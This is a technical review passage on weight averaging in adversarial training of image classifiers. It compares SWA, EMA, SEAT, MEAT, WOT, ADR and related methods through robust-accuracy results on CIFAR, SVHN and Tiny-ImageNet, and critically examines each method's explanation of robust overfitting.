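*Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* reports AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for selected and last weights, with and without SWA, so the effects of averaging and selection can be separated. In its experiments, SWA started after the first cut in the learning rate.

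| Network | Weights | Selected | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of ResNet-18 | Plain | 48.02% | 42.48% |
| Variant of ResNet-18 | Averaged | 48.93% | 48.61% |
| Wide ResNet | Plain | 51.77% | 46.78% |
| Wide ResNet | Averaged | 53.38% | 52.25% |

For the smaller network, the selected average is 6.45 points more robust than the last plain checkpoint. Selecting a plain checkpoint instead of taking the last one accounts for 5.54 of those points, and averaging adds the other 0.91. For the Wide ResNet, selection accounts for 4.99 points and averaging adds 1.61.

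Applying the two steps in the opposite order makes averaging look much more valuable. For the smaller network, averaging alone raises robust accuracy by 6.13 points over the final unaveraged weights, and selection then adds only 0.32. Averaging and selection mostly prevent the same loss, so whichever is applied first accounts for most of the gain. A team that can't set aside images for validation can therefore get most of the benefit from averaging alone, at least on CIFAR-10.

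### Where averaging loses to one checkpoint

The same study also compared SWA with selected plain checkpoints on other datasets, networks and training losses. SWA did better in seven of the eleven comparisons under AutoAttack and worse in four. The median difference was only 0.21 points in SWA's favor, and seven of the eleven differences were smaller than half a point.

Differences that small may be due to chance. Suppose exactly one of two networks withstands the attack on 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If the networks are equally robust overall, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 32 images (√1,000), or 0.32 percentage points. Variation between training runs adds to this error.

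Four differences were larger:

- On Tiny-ImageNet, averaging raised robust accuracy from 14.39% to 17.94%.
- On CIFAR-10 with the variant of ResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy from 47.43% to 48.61%.
- For a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, it lowered robust accuracy from 53.08% to 51.43%.
- On SVHN, it lowered robust accuracy from 45.72% to 40.24%.

The gain on Tiny-ImageNet may partly reflect a weak baseline. Pan and Yao's plain network, which has the same design, reached 17.04% on that dataset even though it was probably overfitted. The CIFAR-10 gain is also uncertain, because the study elsewhere reports 48.02% instead of 47.43% for what seems to be the same kind of selected network. Using 48.02% halves the gain to 0.59 points.

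The losses may be due more to selection than to averaging. Wherever the study gives both figures for the average, these comparisons use the one for the last state, so a selected plain network was probably compared with an unselected average. This would put the average at a serious disadvantage on SVHN, where Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall even before the first cut in the learning rate. If the same happened here, SWA started too late and averaged only overfitted states. A selected average that started earlier might have done much better, but the study doesn't report one.

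The researchers also had less reason to tune SWA than to tune their own method, which learns how to recombine past weight changes. They did try using held-out images to choose SWA's settings on CIFAR-10, but the result was slightly worse (48.22%).

Averaging had similar effects when the study repeated the four-dataset comparison with attacks that limit the overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) instead of the largest change to any pixel value. It again reduced robustness on SVHN, by 4.37 points, and increased it most on Tiny-ImageNet, by 5.79 points.

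### Effects on clean accuracy

Averaging seems to reduce clean accuracy in some experiments and raise it in others, but much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Clean accuracy usually keeps rising after robust accuracy peaks, so an averaged network looks worse on unaltered images when compared with the final unaveraged weights than when compared with a checkpoint selected for robust accuracy.

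In *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory*, for example, the selected average of a ResNet-18 variant classified 84.19% of unaltered images correctly, 2.86 points more than the selected plain checkpoint but 0.21 points less than the last plain state. The selected average of the Wide ResNet beat both plain versions on the same measure, by 1.40 and 0.80 points.

Pan and Yao's averaged network reached 82.36% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.99 points below their plain network. But Pang and colleagues measured almost the same accuracy, 82.39%, for a selected plain checkpoint with the same label smoothing. Gowal and colleagues found no clear effect on clean accuracy, which ranged from 83.41% to 86.34% with averaging, while the plain runs averaged 84.85% with a standard deviation of 1.20 points.

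On CIFAR-10, averaging probably lowers clean accuracy little, if at all, compared with a selected checkpoint, and may even raise it. The evidence is weaker for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, because the reported drops of 1.5 to 3.8 points come from comparisons with plain networks that may have used their final weights rather than a selected checkpoint.

### Averaging a clean learner with a robust one

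*Generalist++* uses averaging to reduce the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy directly. Its simplest version trains two networks of the same design side by side, one on adversarial examples and one on unaltered images. If their weights are θ₁ and θ₂, the program updates a third set of weights after every step:

θ′ ← 0.999θ′ + 0.001 · (γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂)

The mixing ratio γ sets the robust network's share of the average. From epoch 75 onward, the program periodically copies the averaged weights θ′ back into both networks, which then continue training separately. This keeps the two sets of weights close enough to average.

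On CIFAR-10, the resulting ResNet-18 had 89.09% clean accuracy and 46.07% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues compare it with plain adversarial training at 84.32% and 44.37%, so their method appears to improve both. But these baseline figures are the same as in the SEAT paper, and comparing with a selected checkpoint would change the conclusion. The *Generalist++* network has 6.6 points more clean accuracy than the selected checkpoint from Pang and colleagues, but 2.4 points less robust accuracy. Compared with SEAT, it gains 5.4 points of clean accuracy and loses 5.2 points of robust accuracy.

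That may be worthwhile for someone who cares more about accuracy on ordinary images, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. The result also doesn't show what averaging a single run can do, because half of the training uses unaltered images and the method combines two networks.

The method also improved accuracy on ImageNet, tested on 5,000 images with a perturbation budget of 4/255. For a ResNet-50, clean accuracy rose from 64.02% to 65.48% and robust accuracy from 34.96% to 35.88%. For a wider network, clean accuracy rose by 0.46 points and robust accuracy by 1.46. These are some of the few results for averaged weights on large photographs, but again they do not isolate the effect of averaging.

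### Averaging in the strongest robust models

Weight averaging was part of the most robust CIFAR-10 models of 2020. Gowal and colleagues combined it with a network of 267 million weights, the TRADES training method and a smoother activation function (the function each artificial neuron applies to its input). They raised the record accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.74% to 57.20% without additional data, and from 59.53% to 65.88% with it. Judging by their separate experiments, averaging accounted for only a modest part of the improvement.

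Later methods near the top of the rankings also used averaging. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, examined DyART, which trains a network to keep its decision boundaries away from the training images. DyART came close to the best published results on benchmarks such as RobustBench, and its developers had used SWA and 10 million generated images to improve performance. Brooks and colleagues left out both to compare the loss functions alone, a sensible choice because averaging can add as much robustness as a new loss.

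By 2026, Pan and Yao could treat averaging as a standard setting for nearly every method in their benchmark. It is less clear how many of the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 use it. Pan and Yao say the leading entries on public leaderboards differ in network design, training length and learning-rate schedule, and increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of generated images, but they do not list which ones average their weights. It is also unclear how many of the leading ImageNet models use averaging. *Generalist++* compares its averaged networks on ImageNet with only two earlier training methods, so its results do not show whether averaging would help the current leaders.

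## Why the average still declines late in training, and what prevents it

An average of overfitted weights is also overfitted, so averaging does not stop robustness from declining late in training. Wang and colleagues trained networks for 200 epochs with and without an EMA of the weights, and tested each at its selected checkpoint and at the end of the run. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

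| Dataset and network | Plain, selected → last | Averaged, selected → last | Lead of the average, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, variant of ResNet-18 | 47.51% → 42.31% | 49.89% → 43.83% | 2.38 → 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 51.94% → 45.87% | 52.65% → 46.34% | 0.71 → 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100, variant of ResNet-18 | 24.84% → 19.80% | 25.83% → 20.51% | 0.99 → 0.71 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, variant of ResNet-18 | 17.29% → 14.19% | 19.47% → 15.56% | 2.18 → 1.37 |

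In all four cases, the averaged network lost slightly more than the plain one. On CIFAR-10, the smaller network lost 6.06 points with averaging and 5.20 without it, so the average's lead shrank by 0.86 points. An explanation therefore has to cover both a large decline that occurs with and without averaging and a small loss in the benefit of averaging.

### How the good states drop out of an EMA

Rebuffi and colleagues write that an EMA "forgets" older weights. In their 400-epoch runs, they used batches of 512 images and a decay rate of 0.999, and cut the learning rate two-thirds of the way through. Ten epochs after the cut, weights from before it still make up about 38% of the average. After fifty epochs they make up less than 1%, and by the end of the run a few millionths. The most robust weights, which come soon after the cut, fade just as quickly.

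Losing the earlier states from the average matters because the late states share the same errors, and averaging removes only errors that vary from state to state. Suppose the best value of some weight is 0. In the middle of a run, while the learning rate is high, four successive states might have values of 1, −1, 1 and −1, which average to 0. Once the network has overfitted, the values might be 0.9, 1.1, 1 and 1, which average to 1, so the average is as wrong as a typical state.

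This probably answers Wang and Wang's question of why averaging inferior states from the middle of training gives a better network, while averaging overfitted states gives a poor one.

### SEAT's explanation: late states are too alike

Wang and Wang blame the learning rate. After each cut, training takes shorter steps, so successive states become nearly identical and averaging them adds little. They call this homogenization and measure it as follows:

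Δₑ = (1/|D|) · Σ over (x, y) in D of [ min over i = 1, …, m of | f(x, y; θₑ) − f(x, y; θₑ₋ᵢ) | ]

Here θₑ is the state at epoch e, and f(x, y; θ) is the output of a network with weights θ for image x and label y. For each image, the measure takes the smallest difference between the current output and those of the previous m epochs. It then averages these differences over the dataset D, so a low Δ means the states are alike. In the experiment, Δ shrank as training went on, and the states became even more alike after each sudden cut in the learning rate.

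The measure exaggerates how similar the states are because it uses the smallest difference, and the mean difference would have been more informative. For example, if a network's output for an image alternated between 0.4 and 0.8 from epoch to epoch, Δ would be zero for any m of at least 2, even though neighbouring states differ by 0.4.

To test their explanation, Wang and Wang trained SEAT on CIFAR-10 with five learning-rate schedules. The staircase schedule cuts the rate in sudden steps, and the warm-up schedule starts with a low rate and raises it early in training. The results are from the best checkpoint of each ResNet-18 run.

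| Schedule | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 80.91% | 54.58% | 45.85% |
| Warm-up | 82.74% | 55.31% | 45.82% |
| Cosine | 83.00% | 55.09% | 50.48% |
| Piecewise linear | 83.70% | 56.02% | 51.30% |
| Cyclic | 83.14% | 56.03% | 51.44% |

Under AutoAttack, the three schedules that change the learning rate gradually beat the other two by about 5 points. A Wide ResNet showed a similar difference, with 55.67% for the piecewise linear schedule and 49.96% for the staircase. Warm-up serves as a control because it changes only the start of training, and it brought no benefit. Under 20-step PGD, however, all five schedules are within 1.5 points of each other. Wang and Wang suggest this is because every state was trained on PGD attacks on the cross-entropy loss, so even a deteriorated average resists that kind of attack.

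The table compares best checkpoints, so it shows how high each average peaked but not how far it fell afterward. Similarity between states does not easily explain the staircase run's lower peak either. If that run also started at a learning rate of 0.01, its rate was 0.001 between the first and second cuts, while the piecewise linear schedule had already fallen below that. The staircase run took shorter steps than the piecewise linear run only after its second cut, around epoch 90, and its average had probably peaked by then.

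The 45.85% may also be specific to this experiment. Wang and colleagues got 49.89% from an EMA of a similar network, apparently with sudden cuts as well.

Gradual schedules do not prevent the decline. SEAT's robustness curves all fell after their peaks, though more slowly with the piecewise linear and cosine schedules than with the staircase. In *MEAT*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained a Wide ResNet with SEAT and a schedule very close to the piecewise linear one that Wang and Wang recommend. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.82% at the best checkpoint, near the original result, but only 47.95% at the end of training. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that mild schedules only delay robust overfitting.

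### What SEAT's Proposition 2 proves

Wang and Wang support their explanation with Proposition 2. They assume that each state comes from the previous one by a gradient step, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ, where gₜ is the gradient and the learning rate ηₜ never rises. They conclude that the averaged network's performance depends on the learning-rate schedule.

The proof starts from the first-order difference between the averaged network's output and a vote among the states. It then replaces the distance between successive states with the learning rate times the gradient, which shows that the difference depends on the learning rates.

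This is true but uninformative, because the weights of any network trained by gradient steps depend on its learning rates, with or without averaging. The proposition does not establish which schedule is better or that robustness falls when the rate is low. Wang and Wang also write that averaging stops helping once the rate drops below a certain value, but the proof contains no such threshold. The cyclic and warm-up schedules also violate the proposition's assumption, since both raise the learning rate at some point.

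### Making the states differ on purpose

If similarity between states were the main problem, making them more varied should help. Hwang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in SWAAT, their method that restarts training from the average after every epoch. A cyclic learning rate did worse than a constant one, the opposite of what SEAT's results suggest, but the methods differ too much for this to be a clear contradiction.

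They also varied the training data between epochs. Drawing 50,000 images at random with replacement each epoch leaves out about 37% of the dataset, so successive states are trained on different sets of images. This lowered robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.08% to 55.67%. Making misclassified images three times as likely to be drawn raised it to 58.56%, but that also trains the network more on images it gets wrong, so the gain may have little to do with variety.

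### Rebuffi's explanation: the states must stay robust

Rebuffi and colleagues expected averaging to help more when successive states keep their robustness. They tested this by comparing ordinary cropping, which leads to robust overfitting, with MixUp, which does not, using the same sudden cut in the learning rate for both.

MixUp's individual states were weaker than cropping's best, but MixUp produced them steadily, while cropping produced good states only briefly, and MixUp's average was more robust. The averaged MixUp network gained robustness throughout training and finished at 55.62%, while the averaged cropping network slowly lost robustness after the cut and finished at 54.44%.

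CutMix's best single set of weights is about as robust as cropping's, and its robustness does not decline late in training. Averaging weights with CutMix gave robust accuracy 3.06 points higher than averaging with cropping. On a network of 267 million weights, CutMix with averaging reached 60.07% robust accuracy without extra data, compared with 57.17% for cropping.

The robustness of an averaged network depends on more than steadiness. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, leads to overfitting just as cropping does, and it gained little from averaging. Yet the averaged Cutout network was more robust than the averaged MixUp network.

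Adding training images also prevents the decline, as Rebuffi and colleagues found with 500,000 extra images, and averaging still helps. The extra images can be generated without outside data. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, used images from a diffusion model trained only on the original training set. The averaged network reached 63.58%, and 64.20% with CutMix.

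### Why CutMix fails on some small networks

Wang and Wang found that CutMix made SEAT less robust on ResNet-18, but two other studies that used networks of about the same size got different results.

| Study | Epochs | Averaged, without CutMix | Averaged, with CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | 120 | 51.30% | 49.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 200 | 49.89% | 49.67% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 400 | 50.52% | 52.28% |

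The effect of CutMix improves with longer training, from −2.20 to −0.22 to +1.76 points. This is consistent with Wang and Wang's explanation of their result, that CutMix images are hard for a small network to learn. But longer training cannot be the whole explanation, because when Wang and colleagues extended their run to 500 epochs, final robust accuracy with CutMix rose only from 49.59% to 49.70%. Rebuffi and colleagues also used the TRADES loss, larger batches and a smoother activation function, any of which could have helped.

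All three studies found that CutMix improved averaged Wide ResNets by between 0.36 and 3.56 points. With the 500,000 additional images, CutMix again helped only the larger network, raising robust accuracy from 65.88% to 66.56% in the one with 267 million weights but lowering it from 63.05% to 62.06% in the one with 36 million.

CutMix can prevent the decline even when it does not raise the peak. In the 200-epoch runs, the small averaged network lost 6.06 points after its peak when trained without CutMix, but only 0.08 with it. The averaged Wide ResNet still fell from 55.11% to 53.60% with CutMix, perhaps because a larger network can memorize more.

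### Smaller cuts and stronger attacks

Wang and colleagues agree that the average declines because the states in it decline, and they trace this to the learning-rate cut. When they halved the learning rate instead of dividing it by ten, the average peaked higher and then declined only slightly. This also fits SEAT's explanation, because a higher learning rate keeps the states further apart.

They also kept the learning-rate cut and strengthened the training attack after it, from 8/255 to 10/255, 12/255 or 16/255, with more PGD steps for larger budgets. Stronger attacks reduced overfitting in both the raw and the averaged weights. At 12/255, the average exceeded 57% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at the usual 8/255. A budget of 16/255 was too strong and reduced robustness. This supports the view that overfitting is the main problem, because the weights improved even though the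 learning rate still fell.

### Taking the median instead of the mean

Hu and colleagues suspect that overfitting gives some weights abnormal values, which a mean includes but a median can ignore. Their method, MEAT, works as follows:

1. Train normally for the first half of the run, which is 60 of 120 epochs.
2. From then on, keep the past states and, for each weight separately, take the median of its values. The number of states grows as training continues.
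3. Pass the training data through the resulting network to recompute its batch normalization statistics.

They tested it on a Wide ResNet, with these results under AutoAttack:

| Method | CIFAR-10, best → last | CIFAR-100, best → last |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.62% → 41.99% | 22.48% → 16.98% |
| SEAT | 54.82% → 47.95% | 29.70% → 22.08% |
| Weight averaging | 52.79% → 49.88% | 28.83% → 25.19% |
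| MEAT | 55.20% → 54.26% | 30.64% → 27.42% |
| Weight averaging with IDBH | 55.72% → 55.70% | 30.89% → 31.01% |
| MEAT with IDBH | 56.13% → 55.89% | 31.12% → 31.23% |

MEAT declined by less than a point on CIFAR-10 but by more than 3 points on CIFAR-100. IDBH, a data augmentation method, prevented more of the decline. With it, ordinary averaging hardly declined, and the median added at most 0.41 points. The gains over plain training look too large because the plain network is weak. Wang and colleagues reached 51.94% with a checkpoint selected from plain training of a network with the same design.

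The reasoning behind the median is doubtful. A median ignores a minority of unusual values, but overfitted states are not a minority late in training. If a weight is 0 in two earlier states and 1 in three later, overfitted ones, the median is 1, the overfitted value, while the mean is 0.6. The late states also lie close together because the learning rate is low by then. In Hu and colleagues' schedule, the rate at epoch 60 was about 55 times the final rate, so the outliers are more likely to be early, noisy states than overfitted ones.

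The median also acts like checkpoint selection when weights drift in one direction. If a weight only rises or only falls, its median is its value at the middle checkpoint. If every weight moved like that, MEAT would return the middle checkpoint in its window, which is epoch 90 at the end of the run. Overfitting would then appear later in MEAT's weights even if the median removed no abnormal weights.

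Another problem is that MEAT takes the median of each weight separately, although a network's output depends on its weights in combination. Suppose a network multiplies its input by the sum of three weights, and three of its states have weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each state returns the input unchanged, as does their mean, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). But the median of each weight is 0, so the median network always returns 0. The states of a real run lie much closer together, which limits the error, but the argument that a weight average approximates a vote does not apply to the median.

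Hu and colleagues support their account with a histogram in which MEAT's weights are more tightly clustered than those of ordinary adversarial training. But the histogram compares different weights in one layer, whereas the median is taken over a single weight's values at different times, so a weight that has been large throughout the second half of training stays large.

MEAT may work simply because it keeps older states. This is hard to judge because the paper describes its weight-averaging baseline first as an EMA and later as an equal mean. If it was an EMA, MEAT's longer memory could explain the smaller decline. If it was an equal mean over the same states, the median seems to have some advantage that the paper does not explain. The median also requires storing the past states. Saving a network with 36 million weights once per epoch for 60 epochs takes about 8.6 gigabytes.

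### Start epoch, decay rate and labels

Dong and colleagues report that the benefit of SWA may depend strongly on when averaging starts and on its decay rate. Their experiments combine averaging with knowledge distillation in runs of 160 epochs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 80 and 120. On CIFAR-10, the gap between best and last robust accuracy was 0.09 points when SWA started at epoch 80. With an EMA with a decay rate of 0.999 instead, the gap was 0.96 points when averaging started at epoch 80 and 1.00 when it started at epoch 0.

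These results suggest that the type of average matters much more than the start epoch. The EMA started at epoch 80, as did the average in the SWA run, which apparently used an equal mean. Starting the EMA at epoch 0 could hardly make a difference, because states from the first 80 epochs have practically vanished from it by the end. The start epoch should matter for an equal mean, however, because every state it includes keeps an equal share. This retention of early states is also consistent with the small late decline of the equal means in *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory*.

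Better training labels can keep the weights from deteriorating in the first place, whereas a longer memory only limits the share of deteriorated weights in the average. Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to wrong labels, so they replaced each label with a mixture of the original and the prediction of an adversarially trained network, and tuned the mixture on validation images. This reduced the gap between the best and last checkpoints to 0.25 points without averaging. With EMAs, the gap fell to 0.10 points or less, compared with about a point for the same EMAs without the new labels.

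### What each explanation accounts for

Similarity between late states can explain why the average's lead over the raw weights shrinks, but not why the average gets worse. An average of identical states is exactly as robust as each of them, so if the raw weights held their robustness, the average would too. In the four comparisons by Wang and colleagues, the raw weights declined 79% to 96% as much as the average did. SEAT's explanation therefore covers only a small part of the decline, although gradual schedules may still be worth using because they gave higher peaks in SEAT's experiments.

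The average declines mostly because the individual states overfit. This also explains why remedies as different as CutMix, extra images, better labels and stronger attacks all work. The CutMix results alone would not establish this explanation, because the snapshots that Rebuffi and colleagues compared were varied as well as equally robust, so either property could account for the results.

Their hypothesis is less accurate about how much averaging gains. In their own runs, the gain was largest without augmentation, and Gowal and colleagues measured a smaller gain with extra images than without them. The hypothesis predicts the opposite in both cases.

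## Uses of past weights other than a fixed average

An EMA or an equal mean fixes each past state's share in advance, regardless of whether that state is overfitted. Other methods use the trajectory more selectively. Some learn from held-out images how much of each weight change to keep, while others use the averaged network to produce training labels or use past weights to restrict later weight updates.

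### Learning how much of each change to keep

*Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* introduces Weighted Optimization Trajectories, or WOT, which combines changes in the weights instead of the weights themselves. In a 200-epoch run, the program repeats this cycle from epoch 100 onward:

1. Starting from the current weights w₀, carry out 400 ordinary steps of adversarial training and store the total change as Δ₁.
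2. Do this three more times to get Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄.
3. Go back to w₀ and form the weights w₀ + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + α₃Δ₃ + α₄Δ₄, with all four coefficients at zero.
4. Attack held-out images and adjust the coefficients by gradient descent to lower the loss on them, keeping each coefficient between 0 and 1.
5. Continue training from the resulting weights.

Each cycle takes 1,600 steps, or about four epochs. If every coefficient is 1, the network keeps the weights that ordinary training produced, and if every coefficient is 0, it returns to the weights it had at the start of the cycle.

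Averages of the states lie between these extremes. If w₁ to w₄ are the states after each block of 400 steps, their equal mean is w₀ + Δ₁ + ¾Δ₂ + ½Δ₃ + ¼Δ₄. More generally:

w₀ + Σαᵢ Δᵢ = (1 − α₁)w₀ + (α₁ − α₂)w₁ + (α₂ − α₃)w₂ + (α₃ − α₄)w₃ + α₄w₄

The coefficients on the right add up to 1, as in a weighted average, but some are negative if a later change has a larger α than an earlier one. For example, α = (1, 0, 1, 1) gives w₁ − w₂ + w₄. WOT can therefore remove a harmful change from the middle of a cycle and keep the changes around it, which an average with positive coefficients cannot do.

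A block-wise version learns a separate coefficient for each group of layers. The ResNet-18 variant has six groups, so it has 24 coefficients per cycle instead of four. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack. WOT's figures are from the end of training.

| Dataset and network | Plain, selected checkpoint | WOT | Block-wise WOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, variant of ResNet-18 | 47.43% | 48.36% | 48.96% |
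| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 51.77% | 52.88% | 53.89% |
| CIFAR-100, variant of ResNet-18 | 23.69% | 24.41% | 25.26% |
| SVHN, variant of ResNet-18 | 45.72% | 50.42% | 51.83% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, variant of ResNet-18 | 14.39% | 17.10% | 18.77% |

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary average gives most of this gain. Block-wise WOT beat the study's selected SWA networks by only 0.03 points on the smaller network and 0.51 on the Wide ResNet. WOT also adds less to training methods that already limit overfitting. It raised robust accuracy by 1.29 points with TRADES, but by 0.35 with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights.

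### A learned stop, and what it costs in data

Part of WOT's benefit seems to come from learning when to stop changing the weights. The average coefficient fell close to zero after about epoch 150 for the smaller network and about epoch 100 for the Wide ResNet, so each later cycle ended with almost the same weights it started with.

Selecting a checkpoint also in effect stops training early, and it gained 5.54 points over the final plain weights on the smaller network and 4.99 on the Wide ResNet. Block-wise WOT gained 6.48 and 7.11 points, so the learned combination added about 0.9 and 2.1 points beyond checkpoint selection. The coefficients may be small because the search starts at zero in every cycle and did not move far, so they don't prove that the late changes were harmful.

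WOT needs images the network has not trained on to learn its coefficients. When the researchers used the same number of training images instead, robust accuracy was 41.02%, lower than the 42.48% of the final weights from plain adversarial training. The loss on training images keeps falling as the network overfits, so it doesn't show when to stop.

The researchers held out 1,000 images for CIFAR-10, 2,000 each for CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and 10,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, a tenth of its training set. Adjusting the network's weights directly on the held-out images was much less effective, with 45.26% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network with millions of adjustable weights can memorize 1,000 images, which is not possible when adjusting only a few coefficients.

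Held-out images used to fit the coefficients may also be less useful for choosing a checkpoint. For the Wide ResNet with block-wise WOT, the checkpoint with the best validation score reached 52.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.66 points below the last checkpoint. WOT added little training time, taking 135 minutes for 100 epochs instead of 129, and raised memory use by about a tenth.

### Using the averaged network to write labels

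Dong and colleagues took their improved labels partly from a separately trained network. Such a network is called the teacher, and the one that learns from its predictions is the student. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, avoid the separate network by using an EMA of the student's own weights as the teacher. Their method, ADR, makes a new label for each training image as follows:

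1. Run the unaltered image through the averaged network and divide its output scores by a temperature τ before converting them to probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. On CIFAR-10, τ falls from 2.5 to 2 during training.
2. Set the teacher's share of the label, λ, which rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training. If the teacher prefers a wrong class, subtract the gap between that class's probability and the true class's probability, but don't let the share fall below zero.
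3. Mix the teacher's probabilities, in this share, with the original label.
4. Use the mixed label both to attack the image and to update the student, then update the average.

Suppose the teacher gives an image of a cat probabilities of 0.5 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.2 for everything else. With λ = 0.95, the mixed label would give "dog" 0.475 and "cat" only 0.335. ADR lowers the teacher's share of the label by the gap between its "dog" and "cat" probabilities, from 0.95 to 0.75, which gives "cat" 0.475 and "dog" 0.375. This correction always leaves the true class with the highest probability.

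A researcher can return the average as the final model, use it as a teacher, or do both, so the experiments separate the two uses. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the selected checkpoint.

| Dataset and network | Plain | Average returned | Average as teacher | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.81% | 49.93% | 50.38% | 50.85% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 52.12% | 53.97% | 53.25% | 54.10% |
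| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.95% | 26.27% | 26.87% | 27.51% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 28.45% | 30.22% | 29.35% | 30.46% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 18.06% | 19.30% | 19.46% | 20.23% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Wide ResNet | 20.76% | 22.77% | 21.85% | 23.01% |

On ResNet-18, using the average as a teacher worked slightly better than returning it, and doing both was about a point better than returning it alone. On the Wide ResNet, returning the average worked better than using it as a teacher, and the new labels added only 0.13 to 0.24 points. Wu and colleagues did not retune the temperature and mixing share for the larger network, so the new labels might have helped more with better settings.

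ADR reduces the late decline but does not prevent it. With ADR, ResNet-18 fell from 50.38% to 47.18% on CIFAR-10, compared with a fall from 48.81% to 43.19% without it. One likely reason is that the teacher deteriorates too. Its decay rate of 0.995 means it mostly averages weights from roughly the last 200 steps, or about half an epoch, so late in the run it consists almost entirely of overfitted weights.

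The labels require only one extra pass through the network per image, but combining them with other methods does not always help. On CIFAR-10, adding ADR to TRADES with averaging and AWP lowered robust accuracy from 51.25% to 50.59%.

### Matching the average's predictions

A teacher can also guide training without replacing the labels. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, keep the original label y and add a penalty to the loss:

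ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y ) + λ · ‖ f(x + δ; θ) − f(x; θ′) ‖²

Here f gives class probabilities, θ is the student's weights and θ′ is their EMA. The penalty pulls the student's prediction for the altered image towards the averaged model's prediction for the clean one. The penalty starts at epoch 100 of 200, when the learning rate first falls, and the program returns the averaged weights at the end.

On CIFAR-10, the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any ResNet-18 checkpoint rose from 46.96% to 50.75%. At the end of training, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images was 17 points instead of 42. When the penalty started at epoch 1, robust accuracy was 49.63% and clean accuracy fell from 83.56% to 79.46%. This is consistent with an early teacher giving poor guidance.

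Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in overfitting to the penalty rather than the average. In their comparison, the averaged teacher and a student without an EMA had almost the same gap between training and test accuracy, and both gaps were far smaller than with plain training. The teacher was more robust just after the learning-rate cut, but the student was nearly as robust by the end.

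It is unclear from the description what this comparison isolates. If the student learned from the averaged teacher, the result shows only that *returning* the average is unnecessary. Another of their experiments is better evidence, because it used the current network as its own teacher, with no past weights. The penalty still reduced overfitting substantially, though with some loss of clean accuracy. Past weights probably also help, because the gap shrank further as they raised the teacher's decay rate from 0.90 to 0.999.

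### When a robust teacher causes overfitting

A teacher can also make overfitting worse. Lee and Chung trained students on the predictions of an earlier network of the same kind. The students overfitted less than usual when the teacher was that network's most robust checkpoint, but more than usual when it was the last checkpoint. Separately trained teachers gave equally mixed results, even when they were highly robust.

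They trace the failures to the same hard images that they blame for robust overfitting in general. In their simplified two-class model, write z for the student's score for the correct class and p for the probability that the teacher gives that class. The slope of the distillation loss with respect to z is then:

σ(z) − p, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For a hard image, z starts near 0 and σ(z) is about ½. If the teacher is equally unsure, p = ½, so the slope is zero and the image does not change the student. If the teacher is confident, p is close to 1, so the slope is near −½ and pushes the student to memorize the image's noise. A larger teacher can use features that the student cannot, so its confidence may be justified, but it may still be a bad teacher for that student.

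Lee and Chung therefore recommend choosing teachers by how uncertain they are on these hard images. An average of the student's weights has an advantage because it shares the student's design and should find mostly the same images hard. But this advantage may disappear once both networks have memorized those images, which would explain why the last checkpoint is a bad teacher.

Lee and Chung's theory also casts doubt on one part of ADR. When the averaged network confidently chooses the wrong class for an image, ADR reduces the network's share in the label and moves the label back towards full confidence in the true class. These images are often hard ones, whose labels should remain uncertain according to the theory.

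### Keeping only part of each epoch's change

SWAAT restarts training from its average at the end of every epoch. Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training, or PIAT, also feeds past weights back into training, but it increases their share as training continues. He, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PIAT*, proposed it as a way to make full use of historical information. The later version, by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, uses this rule after epoch n:

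θ′ₙ = λθ′ₙ₋₁ + (1 − λ)θₙ, with λ = (n + 1)/(n + 10)

The next epoch starts from θ′ₙ. This looks like an EMA, but because each epoch starts from the interpolated weights, θₙ equals θ′ₙ₋₁ plus the change made during that epoch, Δₙ. Substituting this gives:

θ′ₙ = θ′ₙ₋₁ + 9/(n + 10) · Δₙ

PIAT therefore keeps a shrinking fraction of each epoch's change, from 82% after the first epoch to 13% after epoch 60 and 7% after epoch 120. It resembles WOT with one coefficient per epoch, set by a formula instead of chosen using held-out images. Over 120 epochs the fractions add up to about 23, so if every epoch's change had the same size and direction, the network would move as far as in 23 ordinary epochs. Some of the protection against overfitting may therefore come from slower training. A much longer run could test this.

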